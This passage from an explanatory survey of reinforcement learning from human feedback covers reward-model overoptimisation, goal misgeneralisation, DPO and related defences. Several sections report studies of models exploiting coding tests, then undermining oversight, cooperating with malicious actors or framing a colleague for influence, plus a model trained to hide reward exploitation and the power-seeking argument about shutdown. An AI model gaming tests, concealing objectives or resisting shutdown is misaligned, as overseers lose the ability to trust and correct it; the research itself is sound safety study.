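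No such limit exists if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t². Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion answers. Consider a policy that writes one of those answers once in every thousand replies and otherwise copies the reference policy. Its KL is at most

0.001 × log(10¹²) = 0.028 nats

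The policy's average score from the reward model has gone up by more than 1,000. If the reward model's errors are unrelated to quality, the policy's average true reward hasn't changed.

A policy that exploits even larger errors less often can get a higher score at a lower KL. If one reply in 10,000 has an error above 100 million, the KL is under 0.004 nats and the score rises by more than 10,000. A fixed KL penalty therefore can't stop the score from growing without limit while the true reward stays the same. Researchers call this catastrophic Goodhart.

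A real network gives finite scores to a finite number of answers, so the infinite version can't happen. In practice, it matters whether the errors are heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach. Capping the scores removes the extreme errors, but it wouldn't have helped in Gans's example, where every score lies between 0 and 1 and the ranking is off by 0.02.

### Frozen and refreshed reward models

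So far, the reward model has stayed fixed while the policy changed. Developers can instead keep collecting judgements on the policy's current behaviour. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) compared the two approaches on nine games.

In their normal method, an agent first imitated an expert's play and then trained on a reward model. A judge, usually a script that knew the game's score, compared clips of about 1.7 seconds. In runs with the full set of 6,800 comparisons, the judge made 500 at the start and the rest throughout training. The researchers then froze the reward model from the most successful run on each game and trained a new agent on it from the beginning.

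The new agent didn't do significantly better on any game, even though its reward model was already finished. It did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The agent found loopholes in the reward model, and its predicted reward shot up as its score in the game collapsed.

The frozen model had learned from the same 6,800 comparisons used to train a successful agent, but it had no labels on the new agent's behaviour. When feedback continues, a loophole soon appears in the clips, the judge marks it down, and the reward model learns to stop rewarding it. The researchers saw temporary drops in the score during normal training, especially with noisy labels, but saw persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen.

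This is good evidence for refreshing the reward model, but refreshing depends on a judge who can recognise a loophole. The scripted judge always could, but human contractors sometimes made things worse by preferring clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating useless behaviour and more feedback of the same kind would not have got it out.

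Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much refreshing should help. Suppose developers split training into k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k, with a new reward model each time. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round gains

(d/k)(α − β log(d/k))

and the total is

d(α − β log d + β log k)

The improvement over a single round is βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, the total gain would rise from 1.8 with one round to 4.3 with four.

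New reward models help because each round ends before the policy has gone far beyond the data. They don't reduce the losses that α captures, such as those from random noise. The assumptions can't hold for long, because the same formula implies that the best achievable gain is proportional to the number of rounds, so 100 rounds would be 100 times as good as one. The researchers say the prediction must break down at some point, and they left testing it to future work.

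Aouad and colleagues derive their limit by assuming that the pairs are chosen without any knowledge of the rewards, so it doesn't settle how far refreshing can go. In repeated training, each policy is shaped by earlier judgements, and its answers supply the next set of pairs. Labels on those pairs should be more useful than labels on random answers, but the theory doesn't cover them.

Refreshing can also go wrong when a system influences who supplies its labels. Suppose a chatbot becomes wordy and users who want short answers stop using it. The remaining users' votes would favour long answers more than before, and a reward model trained on those votes would make the chatbot wordier still. Every label would be new and honest, but the policy would have helped to select who gave it. Developers could detect this by keeping a fixed panel of judges or asking people who had left.

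### Ensembles, pessimism and regret

Other defences try to make a fixed reward model harder to exploit. One is to train several reward models and average their scores, so that an answer has to exploit errors in most of them. With the equal variances used earlier, averaging four models with independent errors cuts the noise variance to a quarter and raises the share of the apparent gain that is real from 50% to 80%. But models trained on the same comparisons tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the real share rises only to 54%.

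A stricter version subtracts a penalty when the reward models give an answer different scores. This doesn't catch answers that they all score too highly. For example, four reward models that have each learned to favour length will all give a long answer a high score, so the penalty will be small.

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), another pessimistic method, considers every reward function within some distance of the learned one and picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) argues that this is too cautious. Its method, DRRO, minimises worst-case regret, where regret is how far the policy's reward falls short of the best policy's under the same reward function.

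The three answers to the panicking presenter show the difference. The warm answer scores 2, the vague one 1 and the blunt one 0. Suppose these scores could be wrong by a total of 2.

| Policy | Worst average reward | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always warm | 0 | 1 |
| 75% warm, 25% vague | 0.25 | **0.75** |
| 50% warm, 50% vague | **0.5** | 1.5 |

DRO chooses the 50–50 policy because the warm answer might be worth 0. DRRO chooses the warm answer 75% of the time. If the warm answer were worth 0, a policy that relied on it would do badly, but its regret would be limited because the best alternative would earn only 1. The 50–50 policy's regret is largest when the warm answer is even better than its score suggests.

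Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned reward ranks every answer correctly, this method achieves at least as much true reward as DRO. That assumption excludes the most worrying case, where the reward model ranks a bad answer first, which is what causes the failure in Gans's example.

In practice, nobody can list every possible answer, so the algorithm adds a bonus to sampled answers. The bonus tends to favour answers that score well but that the policy rarely gives. The allowance for error grows as the policy moves away from its starting point.

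The researchers compared nine methods using a policy with 0.5 billion parameters. A larger reward model served as the gold standard, and the proxy agreed with it on 85.7% of pairs. The table gives each method's highest gold reward during training, averaged over five runs, and the proxy reward at the same point, both measured as gains over the initial policy.

| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL (nats) |
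|---|---|---|---|
| DRRO, full version | **1.43** | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| DRRO, simpler version | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Ensemble with disagreement penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| BSPO (avoids unfamiliar answers) | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| InfoRM (filters out irrelevant features) | 0.87 | 2.90 | 45 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

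Six of the seven defences had a lower peak than plain PPO. However, the peak only shows what a method could achieve if developers knew exactly when to stop training, and some defences are meant to limit the damage when they don't. A method with a lower peak and a gentle decline could therefore be safer. Earlier results for ensembles were more favourable. Aouad and colleagues cite work showing that ensembles and pessimistic adjustments can reduce overoptimisation, including a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

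The winning method also relied on a stronger reward model, which developers may not have. Wang and colleagues set the method's initial allowance for error by comparing the proxy with this stronger model on a small set of prompts, and they recommend using it to tune the other settings. DRO received the same allowance, so the comparison between the two methods is fair. A team with a stronger reward model could consider training on it directly, unless it is too slow or expensive to run throughout training. The test also used one small policy and no human judges. The method can still make a policy worse if training goes on too long.

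*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward model's internal structure. An ordinary reward model combines thousands of features, each of which can push the score up or down. The new model describes an answer by a small number of active features, none of which can be negative, and adds up their weighted values. It treats both the features and the weights as uncertain and learns a distribution for each. The idea is that a model limited to a few features will drop those that predict people's choices by accident.

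Duan and colleagues report that this method substantially reduces overoptimisation and makes the score easier to interpret. The method should work best against weak or inconsistent shortcuts. But if length predicts people's choices throughout the training data, a model trained to rely on a few useful features is likely to keep length as one of them. Developers might at least be able to see this, and could then collect comparisons in which the shorter answer is better.

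## Which problems come from policy learning itself?

A policy can behave badly even when it is trained with a perfect reward model. Leike and colleagues call this problem the reward-result gap. They define it as the difference between the reward model used to train an agent and the reward function the agent seems to be maximising, which inverse reinforcement learning infers from its behaviour. Nobody can measure the gap exactly, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. But the definition distinguishes errors in the reward model from a policy's failure to learn what the model rewards.

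### Policies that never find the good behaviour

A policy can learn only from what it tries. Suppose a chatbot gives the panicking presenter a warm answer once in 1,000 attempts, and GRPO samples eight answers at a time. Only 0.8% of the groups will contain a warm answer, and the policy learns nothing about warm answers from the rest, however highly the reward model would score one. Sparse rewards cause a similar problem. If an agent fixes a difficult bug once in 10,000 attempts and gets no credit for partial progress, nearly every attempt scores zero and training has nothing to reinforce.

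Training can also stall early if developers choose poor settings or if the rewards are far too large or too small. Leike and colleagues cite proofs that even a Bayesian agent that updates its beliefs perfectly can fail to find the best policy if it explores too little.

Developers can often spot these failures because the policy scores badly on the reward it was trained on. Leike and colleagues suggest that the reward may need to account for the agent's weaknesses, for example by steering it away from unsafe situations before it reaches them. The two steps would then be less separate, because the reward would depend on how the agent learns as well as on what people want.

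### The right reward and the wrong goal

A policy can also score very well in training but, in a new situation, use the skills it learned to pursue the wrong goal. This is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of points. The game keeps generating new levels, so the agent can't memorise a route, but in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

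The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

The reward was correct in every level, old and new. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward throughout training, so the network learned whichever goal was easier. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn goals that use simpler features or give more frequent rewards than the intended one.

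Success rates can hide this. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with randomly placed coins, but a simple baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time, because an agent heading right often runs into the coin. The paper suggests the standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

More varied training helps a lot. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins across the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But in a maze game where the agent had to find cheese near the top right corner, it kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese's positions covered quite a large area.

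Another maze experiment shows that a reward may leave the intended goal ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake only if the developers cared about lines rather than yellow things, and nothing in training distinguished between those two goals.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, where the training objective is wrong, and notes that a system can suffer from both. The effect of more training can help tell them apart. Training the CoinRun agent on the new levels with the same reward should correct it, because the reward there favours the coin. More training on a faulty reward model, however, would reinforce the fault.

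The distinction is harder to draw when the reward is learned. If people had compared CoinRun clips in which the coin was always on the right, the reward model could also have learned to reward going right. The same gap in the data would then have caused an error in the first step, reward modelling.

Ordinary training maximises average reward, so a situation that comes up once in a thousand levels hardly affects the result. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes minimising the agent's worst shortfall from the best possible reward instead, which gives more weight to situations where the wrong goal does badly. The paper reports promising early results, but also that current versions don't always prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal.

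### Misplaced habits in language models

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found a related failure in commercial chatbots. Developers combine separate datasets for post-training, each meant to teach one behaviour, and the model may link the behaviour to an accidental feature of that dataset. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless request for code, apparently because it contained financial words such as "voucher".

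The researchers used an automated search that writes prompts, scores the replies and builds new prompts from features of the worst cases. Among the 75 results it returned for each model, Haiku 4.5 wrongly contradicted the user in 52% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 9%. Ordinary users would see much lower rates, because the search looks for failures. Rephrasing the prompts reduced the failures only slightly, so they did not depend much on the exact wording.

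The researchers traced many such failures in Tülu 3, whose training data is public, to patterns in its supervised fine-tuning examples. These patterns persisted through the later reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that language models apply trained behaviour in the wrong places, but weaker evidence that they pursue wrong goals, because a misplaced habit needn't involve a goal.

### From exploiting tests to wider misbehaviour

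Training on one behaviour can also change others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups it with goal misgeneralisation as a form of unintended generalisation.

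That experiment used imitation. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning. The researchers told a model about ways to pass coding tests without solving the problems, either in the prompt or in synthetic documents added to its earlier training. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to exploit the tests also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors and tried to undermine oversight.

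The reward was wrong on the coding tasks because it gave full marks for cheating. But it did not favour cooperating with malicious actors, so the wider misbehaviour came from how the model generalised.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) mentions several mitigations that worked, including more varied safety training and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model still learns to exploit them, but the misbehaviour doesn't spread. The tests and rewards are the same with or without this instruction, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that cheating against the developer's wishes fits a generally untrustworthy character, while doing something the developer has allowed does not.

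Anthropic's models and training environments are private, so the replications matter. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the study at the UK government's AI Security Institute with two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model. In most runs the models learned to exploit the tests, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. When the models learned about the exploits from documents, the Olmo models had average misalignment scores between 5.7% and 12.8%, and the GPT-OSS models never learned to exploit the tests. Most of the increase in misalignment came from one scenario, in which an AI trading assistant could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the rules. One Olmo model did so 65% of the time.

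Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so honest solutions failed. Models that learned to exploit the tests became more misaligned, while models trained on a version without the loopholes did not. With inoculation prompting, misalignment stayed close to that of models that had never learned to cheat.

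They also tried to protect the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented such exploits as a useful way to find flaws. The model endorsed this view and defended it when challenged. But after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs against 0.25 to 0.36. The documents had raised its misalignment on one test even before reinforcement learning began. A model's stated view of a behaviour therefore seems a poor guide to how training on that behaviour will change the model.

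### Problems that safety tests can miss

Some mitigations may hide the misalignment instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. But when they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

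They found the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations:

| Share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, questions formatted like code |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |

Further training on 10,000 good conversations didn't fully remove the problem. After inoculation prompting, instructions that resembled the inoculation prompt could bring the misalignment back, even if they meant the opposite. These experiments used imitation, so the problem may be smaller with reinforcement learning. The effect was smaller when the model trained on answers it had written itself. But Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic had also found misalignment in some contexts after training its model with RLHF.

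A policy that aimed at the reward itself would be especially hard to detect. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) describes a 2025 exercise in which researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models while concealing that it did so. Four teams then investigated the model. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the researchers had given it 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that they score recipes higher for including chocolate.

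Researchers deliberately gave this model its objective, so the exercise doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such an objective. But it raises the same difficulty as CoinRun. Wherever the reward model is right, a policy that aims for high scores earns the same reward as one that aims to help people.

### Why do trained models give less varied answers?

Reward training often makes a model's answers more alike, a problem called mode collapse. The solution to the KL-regularised objective predicts when this should happen. For any two answers a and b to the same prompt, the best policy satisfies

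π\*(a) / π\*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

If two answers score the same, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps their relative frequency from before training. Suppose a chatbot initially tells ten jokes equally often, and one scores 0.1 more than the others. After training, the best policy tells that joke 23% of the time at β = 0.1 and 94% of the time at β = 0.02. Without a KL penalty, a policy that always told the same joke would be optimal even if all ten scored the same, because the objective doesn't reward variety.

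*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that preference training makes models' output less diverse, and that people who wrote essays with InstructGPT produced less varied content. It also reports that this loss of diversity isn't inevitable. In its own experiments on supervised fine-tuning, some models' output was more varied than the human text it was supposed to match.

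The cause may lie partly in the human judgements. The same paper describes a 2025 argument that annotators favour typical text. Between two equally correct answers, they tend to choose the one to which the base model (the model before post-training) assigns a higher probability. A reward model that predicts their choices perfectly would therefore reward typical answers, and collecting more comparisons wouldn't help.

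A simple model shows how policy training would amplify this. Suppose the reward is an answer's quality plus α log π_ref(y | x), where α measures the liking for typical text. Putting this into the solution gives

π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality / β)

If the reference policy gives two equally good answers 60% and 40% of the time, training raises the more typical one to 69% when α equals β, and to 88% when α is four times β. The bias arises when human preferences are modelled, but policy training determines how large its effect is.

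Image generators also lose variety. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) attributes this to reward models that favour certain styles, compositions and colours.

Even an unbiased reward model wouldn't fully solve the loss of variety, because variety is a property of a set of answers and the usual reward scores one answer at a time. A person who prefers the same joke in every comparison may still not want to hear it every day. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists remedies that add variety separately, such as asking the model for several answers at once, keeping rare but good answers in the training data, or rewarding novelty.

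### What the policy inherits

The policy also inherits the reference policy's faults. Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts of a certain kind, and the reward model correctly scores that answer 0.5 below the alternatives. At β = 0.1, the best policy still gives it about once in 15,000 replies to such prompts. A service that handled a million of them a day would give the harmful answer roughly 70 times a day. A lower β would make the harmful answer rarer, but would also make the policy exploit the reward model's errors more.

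A model's good habits from before training also carry over. Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 models with simulated users, half of whom rewarded advice that pleased them in the moment but harmed them later. They used GRPO, with each model writing five answers to each message, so a model that rarely suggested anything harmful produced few harmful answers that training could reinforce. This protection disappeared when the models learned from answers they hadn't written.

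The protection also depended heavily on the setting. Larger models exploited users less when acting as therapists (the correlation between model size and exploitation was −0.84), but more when giving general advice (0.81) or answering political questions (0.72). Most standard safety tests did not predict which models would behave harmfully.

Earlier rounds of reward training can also affect an agent's later preferences. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find one coloured shape in a maze and then, in many cases, a second one. They tested 108 agents on pairs of objects the agents had never had to choose between. The choices were fairly consistent, since a single score for each object predicted the more popular object in 90% of new pairs. Agents continued to value features of their first goal after training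 on the second, and reversing the order of the two stages could change their final preferences considerably.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, but the agent in Langosco and colleagues' maze chose colour over shape, so it is hard to predict which feature an agent will learn to follow. These are small agents in toy mazes, but chatbots also go through several stages of training, so their developers can't assume that the last stage overrides the earlier ones.

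### Do optimal agents seek power?

Some researchers argue that capable agents will tend to seek power whatever their goal, because money, resources and staying switched on are useful for almost anything. Sceptics reply that this projects human urges onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turn the claim into mathematics that makes no reference to urges. They define the power of a situation s as

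POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here, V\*(s) is the highest return the agent can get from situation s, R(s) is the reward for already being there, and the average is over many possible reward functions. If each situation's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one situation forever has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two situations and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

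The main argument uses symmetry. Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on, and staying on lets it reach outcome A or B. For any reward function that makes shutdown the best outcome, swapping shutdown's reward with that of A or B makes that outcome the best instead. Staying on is therefore optimal for twice as many reward functions as shutting down. If staying on gave the agent 99 outcomes to choose from, shutdown would be best for only one reward function in 100.

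The theorem assumes an optimal policy, a finite number of situations and an environment with the right symmetries. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the results to near-optimal policies.

There are two good reasons not to apply this directly to trained language models. Developers don't pick reward functions at random, so what holds for most reward functions may not hold for theirs, and they can choose one that penalises resisting shutdown. A chatbot that earns one reward for each answer also has no later steps in which extra options would be useful, although this second reason is weaker for agents that carry out long tasks.

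Trained policies also may not be close to optimal for any reward. They start by imitating human text, learn only from behaviour they try, and may pursue something other than their reward, as the CoinRun agent did. Turner and colleagues leave extending their results from optimal policies to learned ones for future work. A policy could still learn to seek power from human text or from flawed training.

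In the experiments by Golechha and colleagues, the colleague-framing scenario comes closest to a test of power-seeking. The rate ranged from 0% to 71% across models that had learned to exploit coding tests, which suggests that it depends heavily on the model and its training history. The scenario also offered the model an obvious way to gain influence, so it doesn't show how often a model would look for one unprompted.

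## Can either step be removed or replaced?

Both steps add errors, so researchers have tried to do without one or the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which the Olmo 3 team used, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Other methods keep reinforcement learning but take the reward from a program or a written checklist. Imitation, the simplest alternative, uses no preferences.

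### How DPO works

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the exact solution for the best policy under a KL penalty. In that solution, each answer's probability is its reference probability times exp(reward/β), divided by Z. Researchers normally use the formula to get from a reward to a policy, but it also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

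r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term looks like a problem, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer and nobody can compute it. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log [π\*(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − β log [π\*(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)])

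The formula no longer contains a reward. Developers put the policy they are training in place of π\* and make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of

loss = −log σ(β log [π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

This is the usual reward-model loss with β log (π / π_ref) in place of the score. Researchers call that quantity the implicit reward.

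The panicking presenter's three answers show that it works. At β = 1, the best policy raised the probability of the warm answer from 20% to 53% and cut that of the blunt one from 50% to 18%. The logarithms of these new-to-old ratios are 0.97 and −1.02. They differ by about 2, which is the gap between the two answers' original rewards.

For each pair, training raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, though both can fall. Each pair's weight, which sets the size of this push, depends on how badly the implicit reward predicts the choice. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of ½. Once the implicit reward predicts a choice with probability 0.95, that pair's weight falls to 0.05. Without these weights, training could make the model produce degenerate text.

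DPO needs no critic, and the policy generates no answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function matches the implicit reward of some policy, up to a constant for each prompt, so the change of variables loses nothing in principle. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a conversation.

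### What DPO keeps

DPO still learns from human judgements, so it learns their errors too. If judges approve of a convincing wrong answer, or a majority with little at stake outvotes a minority with a lot at stake, DPO trains on the same labels and uses the same formula as the two-step method.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, identify two approximations in RLHF. One replaces comparisons between answers with a score for each answer. The other assumes that a reward model fitted to collected data will also work on the new answers a policy writes. Both they and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey, credit DPO with avoiding the second approximation. DPO does remove the need for a separate model to score unfamiliar answers. But people compared only a few answers, and the policy itself still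 has to generalise from those to all the others.

The first approximation causes trouble when people nearly always agree. Suppose a share p of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the policy can give the two answers any probabilities. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy's odds of giving A instead of B are [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β) times the reference policy's odds. The table shows this multiplier at β = 1, along with the one for identity preference optimisation (IPO), an alternative from Azar and colleagues.

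| Share preferring A | DPO's multiplier | IPO's multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.11 |
| 90% | 9 | 1.49 |
| 99% | 99 | 1.63 |
| 100% | unlimited | 1.65 |

In the last row, the DPO multiplier is infinite for every β, so raising β doesn't help and the penalty for leaving the reference policy no longer works. This is common because most pairs in a real dataset get a single judgement and so look unanimous. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) notes that DPO then overfits the comparisons and ignores the KL term.

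An ordinary reward model has the same weakness in theory, but developers usually stop training it after about one pass through the data. The gaps between its scores therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty can then restrain the policy. DPO has no later stage in which a penalty could do this.

IPO replaces DPO's loss with a square. If h is the difference between the two answers' values of log (π / π_ref), the loss is

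(h − 1/(2β))²

IPO training pushes h only up to 1/(2β). *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) points out that DPO instead pushes the log-ratio of the two answers towards infinity. IPO also doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry formula. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, cites a small synthetic experiment in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it. The drawback is that when each pair has one label, IPO sets the same target margin whether the preferred answer was far better or barely better.

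DPO's loss also depends only on answers that appear in the data. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example with three answers, in which the reference policy never gives the third. If the data only show that people prefer the first to the second, a policy that gives the third answer 90% of the time and the first 10% of the time can minimise DPO's loss. PPO with a KL penalty would not produce this policy, because giving the third answer at all makes the KL infinite.

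Training can make even the preferred answer less likely. Suppose it cuts the preferred answer from 20% to 10% and the rejected one from 20% to 1%. The loss falls, because the preferred answer is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, but 29% of the probability has moved to answers that nobody judged.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, that over-optimisation can occur even in methods without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third method called SLiC. They tried seven values of β for each and had GPT-4 compare the results with the human-written summaries in the dataset.

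Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference policy. With loose KL constraints, policies did best only a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data, then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO was less prone to the problem, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline.

The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL, fitted these win rates well. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL. However, a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the shape alone isn't evidence that both methods fail for the same reason.

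Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues suggest a different cause. There are far more possible answers than comparisons, so many policies fit the comparisons equally well, including some that often give answers outside the data. Suppose there are three answers, all equally likely at first, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one vote for the second over the first. A policy that gives each of those two answers half the time has the lowest possible loss, but so does one that gives each of them 1% of the time and the third answer 98% of the time.

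Two other results make the problem hard to spot during training. The accuracy of the implicit reward was almost unrelated to the win rate among models of the same size, so developers can't rely on it to decide when to stop. The preferred answers also became less likely while the win rate was still rising. The researchers consider this drop normal, because the reference policy has usually trained on those answers and moving away from it tends to make them less likely. The drop became a bad sign only after a certain point.

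Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO can make a policy worse even with unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can give every answer any probability, but a real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so changing one probability changes others.

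Their example has three answers. In terms of the presenter, let the warm answer be worth 3, the vague one 2 and the blunt one 1. The policy has a single adjustable number θ, and it gives the three answers in the proportions e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. At θ = 0 they are equally likely, and the average reward is 2. If almost all the comparisons are between vague and blunt answers, DPO raises θ to make the vague answer more likely than the blunt one. This also makes the warm answer less likely. At β = 1, θ ends up near 1:

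| Answer | True reward | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 3 | 33% | 9% |
| Vague | 2 | 33% | 67% |
| Blunt | 1 | 33% | 24% |

The average reward falls to about 1.85. From the few remaining comparisons, a separate reward model that could give each answer any score would learn that the warm answer is best, and reinforcement learning would then lower θ. Gopalan and colleagues propose fixing this with AuxDPO, which adds variables to the loss so that the policy no longer has to represent the whole reward. They report that it beat DPO at matching held-out human preferences.

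Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, use an ensemble instead. They split the comparisons into separate subsets, train a policy on each, and combine the policies pessimistically, favouring answers the policies agree on. Their guarantee requires the data to cover the answers of only one good policy, rather than those of every possible policy, as DPO's guarantees do. The proof assumes that policies can represent any distribution, an assumption that Gopalan and colleagues reject. An ensemble also can't remove a bias shared by all the subsets, such as a preference for long answers.

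### Is a separate reward model worth having?

There is a good theoretical argument that a separate reward model isn't necessary. A reward model learns about people's preferences only from their comparisons of answers, so it can't add information to those comparisons. The answers a policy writes during reinforcement learning contain no new human judgements either. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy if training finds the exact optimum and the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards.

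Their experiments didn't match this result. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used DPO's loss throughout, so a difference between algorithms couldn't explain the outcome. They trained the offline version directly on human comparisons. For the online version, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, starting from the same language model. The policy then wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, and they trained it on the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was about 10–12 points higher, and the gap stayed roughly the same as they reduced the number of comparisons. Online training even improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, with no new human labels.

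They tested several explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training keeps the policy closer to the reference policy | Used the same regulariser for both versions | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make the optimum easier to find | Nearly tripled the online training data by adding prompts | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Trained on answers from a single policy only | Online training still helped |

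They also found that ordinary reward models predicted held-out human choices better than DPO's implicit reward did. This helps explain the gap, but not why two networks with the same starting point and training data differ.

Swamy and colleagues propose that a function for judging summaries is simpler to learn than one for writing them. Training a reward model finds a fairly simple rule that fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then searches only for policies that do well by that rule. DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the data but aren't optimal for any simple rule. If so, the reward model helps by narrowing the search, and its advantage should disappear with enough data.

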